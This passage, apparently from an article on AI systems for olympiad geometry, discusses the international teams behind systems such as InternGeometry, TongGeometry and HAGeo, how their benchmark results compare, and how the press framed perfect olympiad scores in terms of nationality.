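| December 2025 | InternGeometry | Shanghai AI Laboratory and partners | Not reported | 44 |

The first system to pass the gold medallists' average on the 30 problems is hard to credit to one country. Researchers in three countries built it by combining Google's program with a Chinese mathematician's method. They ran that method in JGEX, whose developers included Shang-Ching Chou and Xiao-Shan Gao, two of the inventors of the deductive database.

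Later teams were mixed too. InternGeometry's authors include a mathematician at the Spanish National Research Council and a researcher with a post at Peking University, one of TongGeometry's home institutions. The team built its engine on Newclid, an open-source program. HAGeo came out of internships at Microsoft. One of its authors, Ying Nian Wu of UCLA, had co-written *Dark, Beyond Deep*, the 2020 paper on "small data for big tasks", with three of TongGeometry's authors.

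Chinese laboratories also compete with one another. Zhao and colleagues compared InternGeometry with systems from ByteDance and Google, but left TongGeometry out of their table. By January 2026, InternGeometry had beaten Google's newer program 44 to 42 on the fuller set, a more recent result than TongGeometry's. That result covered only specialised geometry, and general models from Google DeepMind and OpenAI had already reached gold-medal scores on the whole olympiad paper in July 2025.

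News coverage again emphasized nationality in July 2026, when the South China Morning Post ran a story by Richard Chen under a headline saying that the world's first AI model with a perfect olympiad score "comes from China's RedNote". Huawei announced a perfect score the same week, and Das got perfect scores from three American systems and another Chinese one.
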